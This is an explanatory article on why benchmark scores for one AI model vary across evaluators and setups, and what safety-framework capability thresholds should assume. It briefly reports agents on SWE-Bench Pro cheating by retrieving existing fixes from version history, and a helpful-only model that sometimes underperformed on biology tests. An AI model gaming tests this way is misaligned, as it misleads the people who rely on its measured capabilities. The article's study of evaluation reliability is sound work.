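# Why one AI model gets different benchmark scores, and what safety thresholds should assume

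## What a benchmark score is and how a safety framework uses it

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, with a rule for marking them, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The result is usually a single percentage. The same model often gets several different scores on the same benchmark, though people tend to quote a score as a property of the model. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.4 solved 57.7% of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose public set contains 731 software-engineering tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, got 50.5% when it tested the same model on the same benchmark, as reported in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

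Part of this gap arises because CAIS gave every model a bare command line and no specialised tools. When it let GPT-5.4 use Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, the score rose to 54.7%, which leaves three points unexplained. Which model scores higher also depends on who reports the scores. Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, about four points below OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4. In CAIS's tests on the bare command line, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, six points above GPT-5.4.

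Disagreements like this matter most when a decision depends on the score. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, documents that set out how dangerous a model may become before the developer must add safeguards or stop. Test scores are part of the evidence for how dangerous a model is, so anyone applying a framework has to know what a given score measures.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of the terms used here. A grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a program that compares two strings, a suite of software tests, a second AI model or a person. An evaluation harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. A scaffold, such as Codex CLI, is the software that runs a model as an agent, meaning a system that takes many steps and uses tools to finish a task. The scaffold contains the prompts,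 the tools, the memory and the loop that keeps the model working. Engineers often call both kinds of software "the harness", which causes confusion.

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. Some operators run every model themselves with the same scaffold, as Scale Labs did for SWE-Bench Pro using SWE-Agent. Others collect scores from elsewhere.

The setup is everything besides the model that goes into producing a score: the questions, prompts, sampling settings, scaffold, machines and grading. The spread is how much one model's scores differ across setups. It can be wide even between scores published by large companies. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that developers published with their new models in early September 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's.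 On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Anthropic's table had the higher score, 75.4% compared with 68.3% in Meta's.

### One question on its way to a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a score as the output of a chain of five stages. For a model m, and leaving out the label for the particular benchmark, they write:

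S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula works from the inside out, with each stage using the output of the one before it. D is the dataset, P the prompt, I the inference procedure (the step in which the model generates text), E extraction and scoring, and A aggregation.

GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because its setup is simple. It has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has compared how several widely used code libraries run it. Suppose the correct option for one question is C.

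1. Dataset. The evaluator holds the question, the four options and the answer key. If the key is wrong, nothing later in the chain will repair it.
2. Prompt. A template wraps the question in instructions. OpenAI's simple-evals library tells the model to think step by step and to put its answer on the last line in a set form, "Answer:" followed by a letter. The code that OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models asks only for the letter of the chosen option.
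3. Inference. The model reads the prompt and writes a response. The evaluator has already chosen the temperature, which controls how random the wording is (the default is 0.5 in simple-evals and 1.0 in the gpt-oss code), and a limit on length. If the model hits that limit halfway through its reasoning, the response contains no answer.
4. Extraction and scoring. A program searches the response for "Answer: C", compares the letter with the key and awards 1 or 0. Suppose the model reasoned correctly but finished with "so the third option is right". A strict program finds no letter and awards 0. Epoch AI uses a strict rule of this kind on its own benchmarking hub, and a few older models scored about 15% there, below the 25% that blind guessing would earn.
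5. Aggregation. The harness averages the marks. With 198 questions, each one is worth about half a percentage point. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, so a question that the model gets right in 12 of the 16 runs adds 0.75/198, or 0.38 of a point.

An agentic benchmark such as SWE-Bench Pro has the same five stages, but the middle ones involve much more. The scaffold supplies the prompts, sets which tools the model may use, and controls what happens when a command fails or the working memory fills up. Extraction and scoring consist of running a test suite on the code the agent produced. The scaffold therefore affects both P and I, which is one reason it usually changes scores far more than the wording of a multiple-choice prompt does.

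The nesting helps explain a gap between scores. Changing E or A leaves the model's responses as they were, so an evaluator who kept them can mark them again and measure exactly how much the change moved the score. Changing P or I means generating new responses, so some of the difference will be due to chance. Berriche and colleagues made this distinction when they tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They found that a single choice in the chain could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points, so S(m) can't be treated as a fact about m alone. That is a worst case, typically caused by a setting that stopped one model from giving a readable answer at all. For some of the choices they examined, the median effect was only a few points.

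### Three things a score may describe

Even if the chain has no faults, the evaluator may have been trying to measure any of at least three things, and published charts seldom label which one.

A fixed-setup score, such as CAIS's 50.5% for GPT-5.4, measures a model under the same setup the evaluator uses for every other model. If two models get the same prompts, tools and time limits, the gap between their scores comes from the models or from luck. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but a common scaffold may suit one model better than another. Evaluators can also change their setups over time. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for an older coding benchmark. The models had not changed, but scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

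A deployed-system score measures the product a customer gets, including the model, a particular scaffold and any safeguards the developer has added. GPT-5.4's 54.7% in Codex CLI is close to such a score.

The elicited maximum is the best performance that skilled people could get from the model if they worked hard at it. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, better tools, more attempts, longer reasoning, further training, or a version of the model that does not refuse. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and what the model could achieve with better elicitation.

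Nobody observes the elicited maximum directly. A measured score normally gives a lower bound, since a model that solved a task was able to solve it, but only if the successes were genuine. CAIS found that agents working on SWE-Bench Pro could look up the existing fix in a project's version history or download it, and had to block both routes. The maximum also depends on the time and resources available for elicitation. The best result a hobbyist could get in a weekend may be well below what a government laboratory could get in a year, so "the most the model could do" is vague unless those limits are specified.

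Anthropic's recent models show how much these quantities can differ. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved users, has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Claude Fable 5, for everyone else, has classifiers (separate AI systems) that screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. The current versions also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

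Evaluators therefore had to decide whose answers to count. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, counted the substitute answers, which were used in about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI, another testing company, published results both ways. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

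Both numbers are correct. The 93.18% score is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to buy the product for scientific work with the substitute model switched on. The 55.56% score shows how much Fable 5 contributes by itself with its safeguards running. Neither is much use to a biosecurity team, because neither measures the underlying model's performance on science questions without safeguards.

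### From a danger in words to a number

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers generally describe these thresholds in words. One of Anthropic's, for example, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

Evaluators cannot test for that threshold directly, so they work out what a person attempting the harm would need to do and find tasks that resemble those steps. For the weapons threshold, the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists long virology tasks, a set of virology questions that include images, and a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. The evaluators may then choose a result on such a test as an indicator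 score, which the framework treats as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. One option is to base that score on human performance. For a separate test of RNA design, Anthropic compared the model with 57 human participants.

Each step from a benchmark score to a safety decision loses information. A model can do well on virology questions and still be poor at planning a project, so Anthropic also uses expert red teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model) and trials of how much the model improves people's work. Even then, the company found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had passed the weapons threshold, and chose to treat it as if it had. Safety frameworks also use ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that tracking progress in autonomous software engineering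 is an important part of the company's safety framework.

The elicited maximum is usually the right quantity to compare with an indicator score. The threshold is about what people could do with the model, and a malicious user does not have to accept the evaluator's setup. They can try hundreds of prompts, build a better scaffold or look for ways around the safeguards. If they steal the model, they can remove the safeguards. Scaffolds also improve after a model's release, so the same model may be able to do more in practice over time. A low score under a mediocre setup is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, though a high score is good evidence that it has it, provided the model did not cheat.

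In Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1, for example, refusals lowered the results on several of the weapons-related tests, so the company took some of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, with the training against harmful answers removed. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, although Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The deployed-system score is still useful in a framework. Once a developer accepts that a model has dangerous capabilities, it has to test the product with the safeguards on to find out whether they work.

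Suppose a framework set its indicator score at 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on technical jobs done from a command line. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 80.52%, while R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's system card, reports 84.3%. In both cases, Opus 4.8 took over when the safeguards intervened. The developer could carry on as before under Vals AI's score, but Anthropic's score would trigger the framework's next step.

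A single evaluator can produce the same split, with scores on both sides of 82%. For the successor model, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% with help from substitute models and 79.03% when tasks that received such help count as failures. Only 23 of the 267 tasks received help, and the percentages imply that 16 of those succeeded.

R&D World's table also lists 88.0% for Mythos 5, the version of the June model with fewer safeguards. If the framework addresses misuse by people who might get past the safeguards, 88.0% is the figure to compare with the 82%. It is still one developer's result, and better elicitation could raise it.

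## Check who produced the score and which questions it counts

When two scores disagree, start by finding out whether both evaluators counted the same questions. Doing so takes some reading of footnotes but no new test runs. For each score, write down:

1. Who ran the test, on which version of the model, and when they published the number.
2. Which version of the benchmark they used.
3. How many questions count towards the score, and which ones the evaluator left out.
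4. What the evaluator did with questions that never produced an answer, for example because a connection failed. The evaluator may have retried them, dropped them or marked them wrong.

Suppose an evaluator counts only n of a benchmark's N questions, and the model solves a fraction s of those. Its score on the full set must lie between sn/N, if it fails every missing question, and (sn + N − n)/N, if it solves them all. The width of that range is the share of questions missing, whatever the value of s.

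### Who ran the test, and when

Launch tables often mix the developer's own results with figures from elsewhere, and the numbers can change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 3, 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. In the first copy, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. About three hours later the figure was 78%, and by the next day it was 83%. Astra's own score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead roughly doubled and then shrank.

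OpenAI also raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5% on its internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It then considered changing it back, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact copy of the model, the scaffold and the run. Some of the score changes favoured Anthropic's models. Scores for rivals in such tables usually come from published leaderboards, so it's worth tracing a rival's figure back to whoever ran the test.

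### The 23 missing problems

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 coding problems from real software projects. When OpenAI released its models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it counted only 477 of the problems because the other 23 would not run on its infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI gives o3's score as 69.1%, averaged over four attempts at each problem, which is equivalent to solving 329.6 of the 477.

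o3's score on the full set would be 65.9% (329.6/500) if it failed all 23 missing problems and 70.5% (352.6/500) if it solved them all. The missing problems therefore can't explain a score more than 3.2 points below OpenAI's figure or more than 1.4 points above it.

Evidence on where the true score lies in this range is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5, also on 477 problems. OpenAI later reported 72.8% for the same model on all 500, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*. If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 would have solved only about 7 of the 23 extra problems, so they would be much harder for it than the rest. But OpenAI may also have changed the tools, which could explain some or all of the drop.

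Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It expects the real effect to be far smaller, because 11 of the 16 had each been solved by at least one model in an earlier public set of runs. On the official leaderboard, dropping the 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Anthropic counted 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fixed the rest and used all 500 for later models.

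OpenAI also used the 477-problem set in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, as part of its assessment of AI self-improvement, one of the risks in its safety framework. A helpful-only version of o3 scored 71%, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 67.7% to 72.3%, depending on the 23 omitted problems. If OpenAI had used a cut-off of 70%, those problems could have decided whether the model reached it. OpenAI instead judged that the models lacked the capabilities for its "High" level because they did poorly on more realistic and open-ended tasks.

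Leaving out a few problems matters more as scores approach 100%. Vals AI's results by difficulty on SWE-bench Verified, which it has since archived, imply that Claude Opus 5 failed only about 16 of the 500 problems. An evaluator who left out 23 problems could leave out every one that Opus 5 failed.

### Versions, date windows and smaller sets

Two evaluators can both run every question in a benchmark and still give different tests if its developers corrected it between the two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes one such correction. FrontierMath originally had 350 problems, including 50 in Tier 4, the hardest group. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The changes affected 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. A difference between a Tier 4 score from May and one from July is therefore weak evidence of progress unless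 both models were tested on the same version.

Smaller corrections can matter too. By January 2026, Epoch AI had fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and the other with a faulty question. Its private Tier 4 set had 48 problems at the time, so each fix raised the score of a model that benefited by 2.1 percentage points. Epoch AI could regrade old answers after fixing the grader, but it had to rerun models after fixing the question. Other benchmarks may need similar work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

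Some benchmarks have no fixed set of questions. LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming problems, and evaluators choose a window of dates, mainly to avoid problems a model may have seen in training. DeepSeek reported 65.9% for its R1 model in January 2025, using problems from August 2024 to January 2025. When it released an updated R1 in May, it listed the original model at 63.5% on a window that ran to May 2025. The longer window is a plausible reason for the 2.4-point drop, although DeepSeek may have changed other settings.

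Evaluators also leave out questions that a model can't read. About one in seven questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question academic test, includes an image. Phan and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2025, scored DeepSeek-R1 only on the text questions because it can't process images. A text-only score of 40% would become about 34% if the image questions counted as wrong. Someone comparing reasoning ability might reasonably ignore the image questions, but they should count when the model is being chosen to read laboratory photographs.

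Evaluators also use fewer questions to save money. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random sample of 50 of the 500 problems, so each problem is worth two points. For a model that solves about 70% of the problems, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 6.5 points, compared with 2 points for the full set. Random sampling makes a score noisier but doesn't bias it. Dropping questions because they failed to run can bias it, since the remaining questions are not a random sample and may be easier or harder than the full set.

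### Questions that never returned an answer

The non-profit ARC Prize ran into this problem with o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. At the medium reasoning setting, o3 returned answers to 93 of 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) marks the other seven wrong and gives a score of 53%. Leaving them out would have raised the score to 57%.

At the high setting, o3 returned only 37 answers, and 82% were correct. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the 37 puzzles were unrepresentative. Earlier answers were more often correct, and models at lower settings tended to fail the puzzles that o3 left unanswered. The 82% is therefore almost certainly too high. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give 30%, which is probably too low, since o3 scored 53% with less reasoning.

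Connection errors cause a similar problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records how many questions it marked wrong for this reason. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro soon after release, it retried each failed question at least ten times before marking it incorrect. With Grok 4, it sent questions straight to scoring after a network error or timeout, so they generally got zero. The table shows how the scores would change under other rules.

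| Model and test | Unanswered | Counted as wrong | Left out | Counted as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium), ARC-AGI-1 | 7 of 100 | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| o3 (high), ARC-AGI-1 | 63 of 100 | 30% | 82% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 10 of 290 | 38% | 39% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 3 of 48 | 19% | 20% | 25% |
| Grok 4, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 8 of 48 | 2% | 2.5% | 19% |

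The last column is a mathematical limit rather than a realistic estimate, particularly for Grok 4, which solved only one problem. But a published score of 2% doesn't show that a sixth of the test had technical problems.

The errors often come from the company hosting the model and don't reflect the model's ability. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI ran the same openly available models through different hosting companies. Some hosts rejected requests because too many arrived at once. Epoch AI counted a question as failed after three unsuccessful retries, which substantially lowered those hosts' scores. It used that rule to compare hosts, but normally tries to resolve all errors before publishing a score.

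Retrying later is usually the best remedy. Epoch AI lost 21 of 290 questions when it first tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but didn't have this problem when it ran the model again. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it drew a random sample of 100 FrontierMath problems and retried until all of them finished, accepting a larger standard error to get a complete set of answers.

### The case of o3 and FrontierMath

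A well-known disagreement over a score involved several of these differences. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3 and reported that it solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Other models scored below 2% at the time, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released a model called o3 the following April. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested that model and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

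OpenAI's relationship with Epoch AI made people suspicious. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. Access to solutions would make cheating possible, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated, and there are other explanations for the gap.

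The first difference is the question set. Epoch AI tested o3 on 290 problems and notes that OpenAI's 25% may have come from an earlier set of 180, which would mean o3 solved about 45. Even if all 180 were also in the larger set and o3 would have failed the other 110, it would have scored 45/290, or 15.5%. That is still well above 10%, so the extra problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, tuned for use in products, and that customers would not get as much computation as was available to the preview. In ARC Prize's tests on ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored 76% with less computation and 88% with more, while the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Some of that drop may be due to training data, because OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's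 training and did not train the released model on it directly. Whatever the cause, the December model's results were a poor guide to the model people could use in April.

Epoch AI, which had no part in running OpenAI's FrontierMath evaluation, suggests that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold or let the model reason for longer. Nobody has published how many of the 15 points came from each cause. The two scores could both be accurate, with 25% being what OpenAI could get from an unreleased model and 10% being what Epoch AI got from the released one. The 25% score is more relevant to a safety decision about what OpenAI already had in its laboratory in December 2024.

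### Do developers inflate their scores?

Epoch AI checked for inflated scores by comparing its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores of eight leading models, one from each developer, and found no statistically significant differences. The largest gap in a developer's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta scored at 69.8% and Epoch AI at 67%. Mistral Large's published score of 48.6% was lower than Epoch AI's 51.3%. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had submitted the most common of many answers as a single attempt, which can raise a score.

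This is good evidence against large inflation on that benchmark, but the test could easily miss a small amount. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Mistral's published score came from a third party that the company endorsed. Of the seven models whose developers reported their own results, six had published scores higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points upward. If each published score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, six or more would be above about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of a slight upward tilt in developers' scores.

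Agentic coding tests show larger gaps. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 solved 76.3% of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over all 500 problems. The gu-log blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* says Epoch AI got 68% for the same model, but that figure is second-hand and deserves less weight than OpenAI's. If it is right, the 16 problems that Epoch AI excludes can't explain much of the difference. Even if GPT-5.1 had solved all 16 in OpenAI's test, removing them would lower its score only to 75.5%. The scaffold is a more likely cause, since changing it can move scores on this benchmark by more than ten points.

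Independent scores are not always lower than developers' own, as CAIS's score for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro showed. If dishonesty were the main cause of the gaps, we would expect independent scores to be lower fairly consistently. The gaps seem to depend more on how much software surrounds the model, which would also explain why they are small on GPQA Diamond.

Scores can also differ on simple tests. In 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings, although it couldn't identify which ones because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

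### Choosing the best of several runs

A developer can publish scores that are too high without faking anything. Suppose it tries five configurations, such as five slightly different prompts, and the true score is 70% for each. Each measured score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer publishes the highest.

For k equally good configurations, the expected value of the highest score is:

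E(best) = μ + σ × m(k)

Here μ is the true score, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and m(k) is the average maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For five draws, m(5) is about 1.16, so the published score will average 70 + 2 × 1.16, or 72.3%, which is 2.3 points too high. The best result will be an overestimate unless all five fall below the true score, which has only a 1 in 32 chance of happening. With ten configurations, the average excess rises to 3.1 points.

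Some configurations are better than others, and finding them is a legitimate part of elicitation. But one round of results mixes real improvement with luck. The developer can separate them by running the chosen configuration again and publishing the new score, which will reflect any real improvement without the luck from the first round. If the developer hasn't done this, a reader should at least ask how many configurations it tried.

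OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included a disclaimer, quoted by Forlini, that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Taking the maximum over several reasoning settings introduces this kind of bias, though it will be small if one setting is clearly the best or if OpenAI averaged many runs at each. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can re-run evaluations under different conditions very quickly, and that higher scores help their marketing.

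Safety thresholds can reverse the incentive, because a developer that wants to stay below an indicator score benefits from a low result. The lowest of the same five runs will average 2.3 points below the true score. If a framework lets the developer choose which run to report, the reported score can therefore be too high or too low.

Singh and colleagues examined selection on a much larger scale in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the votes determine the models' ranking. A few developers could privately test several unreleased variants and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the top scorer would appear about two standard deviations better than it was. Real variants differ in quality,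 so some of the advantage would be genuine.

LMArena, which ran the site, rejected the charge of unfairness. It argued that others are not treated unfairly when one developer chooses to submit more models for testing, and that publishing scores for models the public can't use makes no sense. This defense has some merit, because new votes after release will gradually remove the effect of a lucky initial score, but only if the developer releases the same model it tested.

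Singh and colleagues had also found that large developers' models received a disproportionate share of the votes, and LMArena said it would change how it selects models for comparison. Private testing continued, and in August 2025, for example, Google's image model appeared on the site as "nano-banana" before its official release.

Meta was also accused in 2025 reports of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the public model. Meta denied boosting its scores artificially, but Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. Yet in Epoch AI's comparison of eight models, Llama 4 Maverick's published GPQA Diamond score was within the margin of error.

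## Check how the answers were generated

If two evaluators tested the same model on the same questions, the next thing to compare is how they generated the answers. The main settings are the temperature, the reasoning effort, the token limit and the number of attempts. Evaluators often leave some of these at their software's defaults, which differ between tools.

### Temperature, reasoning effort and token limits

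A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has an 88% chance of appearing at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. At T = 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

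The best temperature depends on the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for several open models on SWE-bench Verified. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a negligible difference.

Advice on temperature has changed as models have changed. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and earlier and found that greedy decoding usually did better than sampling. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Llama 3 8B scored 58.5% with greedy decoding but averaged 31.8% at temperature 1. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, tend to need some randomness. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* notes that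 the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models warns against greedy decoding. Yet according to Epoch AI, EleutherAI's widely used evaluation harness defaults to temperature 0, which is greedy decoding, for models reached over the internet. An evaluator who accepts the default may therefore run a model in a way its developer advises against.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. More effort generally raises both scores and costs, as with o3 on ARC-AGI-1. If the setting is left blank, models may run at different effort levels. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) sent no effort setting to two GLM models, and the hosting service used the models' own default, which was the highest level. Another model's default could be lower.

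The token limit caps how much a model can write, usually including its reasoning. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond. A much lower limit can be reasonable for a model that answers directly, but it makes scores harder to compare. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 both with a 1,024-token limit and through Codex CLI without that limit, and treats the two results as not directly comparable.

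If an evaluator raises the effort but keeps a tight token limit, the model may run out of tokens before it answers, and its score can fall. Token budgets and stop sequences (strings that end the response when they appear) caused some of the worst failures in the cybersecurity tests by Berriche and colleagues. Time limits can also lower scores. Lambert reports that allowing three to five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2 raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points.

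### Counting several attempts

The ordinary success rate is pass@1, the average share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. An evaluator can estimate it from one attempt per task or from the average of many. The other common measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a particular task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

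1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 30% chance per attempt, five attempts give 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

This formula applies to one task at a time. A model that averages 30% on a benchmark would have a pass@5 of 83% only if every task were equally hard for it. If it always solved the same 30% of tasks and never solved the others, its pass@5 would still be 30%. Real models fall in between. In another of Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, compared with the 88% expected if all tasks were equally hard. It solved only 15.5% of the tasks on every one of the five attempts, a measure written pass^5.

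Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. The usual method is to run a larger number, n, and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n were all failures. If 3 of 10 attempts succeeded, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over all the tasks.

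The estimator gives 92% for 3 successes in 10, although a true chance of 30% gives 83%. Someone with ten attempts knows only the observed rate, not the true chance. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many sets of ten. If the true chance is 30%, they average 83%. Putting each observed rate into the simpler formula would give an average of 76%, which is too low.

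The choice between these measures can decide whether a model reaches an indicator score. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold on a group of 32 planning and optimisation tasks. The average score was 39.6%, but pass@3 was 56.3%. If the indicator score were 50%, the agent would reach it on pass@3 but not on the average score. For misuse risks, pass@k is the better guide when an attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked, as with many software exploits. It is less relevant when a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker or is hard to recognise.

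### Majority votes

Consensus@k (cons@k) is the score when the evaluator collects k answers to each question and submits the most common one. Unlike with pass@k, the evaluator doesn't need to know which answer is right to choose one.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The chance that at least three of five attempts are right is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

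Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32% by the same calculation. With 64 votes, accuracy rises from 60% to about 95%. When many answers are possible, as in a mathematics competition, the right one can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

How answers are generated can affect comparisons between models, as a dispute over Grok 3 shows. In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a cons@64 score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. A cons@64 score grades the model's most common answer across 64 attempts at each problem. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) describes an OpenAI employee's objection to comparisons with o3-mini at high effort, which scored 86.6% with a single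 attempt.

| Model | Single attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not given |

Both Grok models beat o3-mini if their consensus scores count, but lose to it on single attempts. Consensus scoring also changes which Grok model ranks first. The 93.3% consensus score can be accurate and still not be comparable with the 86.6% single-attempt score.

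Some products now do this kind of work internally, which makes "one attempt" harder to define. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives 38.6% for Grok 4 with tools and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses several agents on each problem. The second score fairly represents what a customer gets from one request, but that request uses much more computation.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

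Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same.

The test has only 198 questions. If a model's chance of answering a question is p, the variance of its mark on that question is p(1 − p), and averaging N independent marks divides the variance by N. For a score near 77%, the standard error is therefore:

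√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or 3.0 points

About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is 5.9 points either way. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or about 8 points, so the experiment can't rule out that a prompt or temperature made a real difference of a few points.

This calculation combines two kinds of noise. Run-to-run noise arises because the model may answer the same question differently next time. Question-sampling noise arises because the benchmark's authors could have written a different, equally good set of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise and data noise and separates them as follows, where pᵢ is the model's chance of solving question i and p is the average of those chances:

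p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p)²

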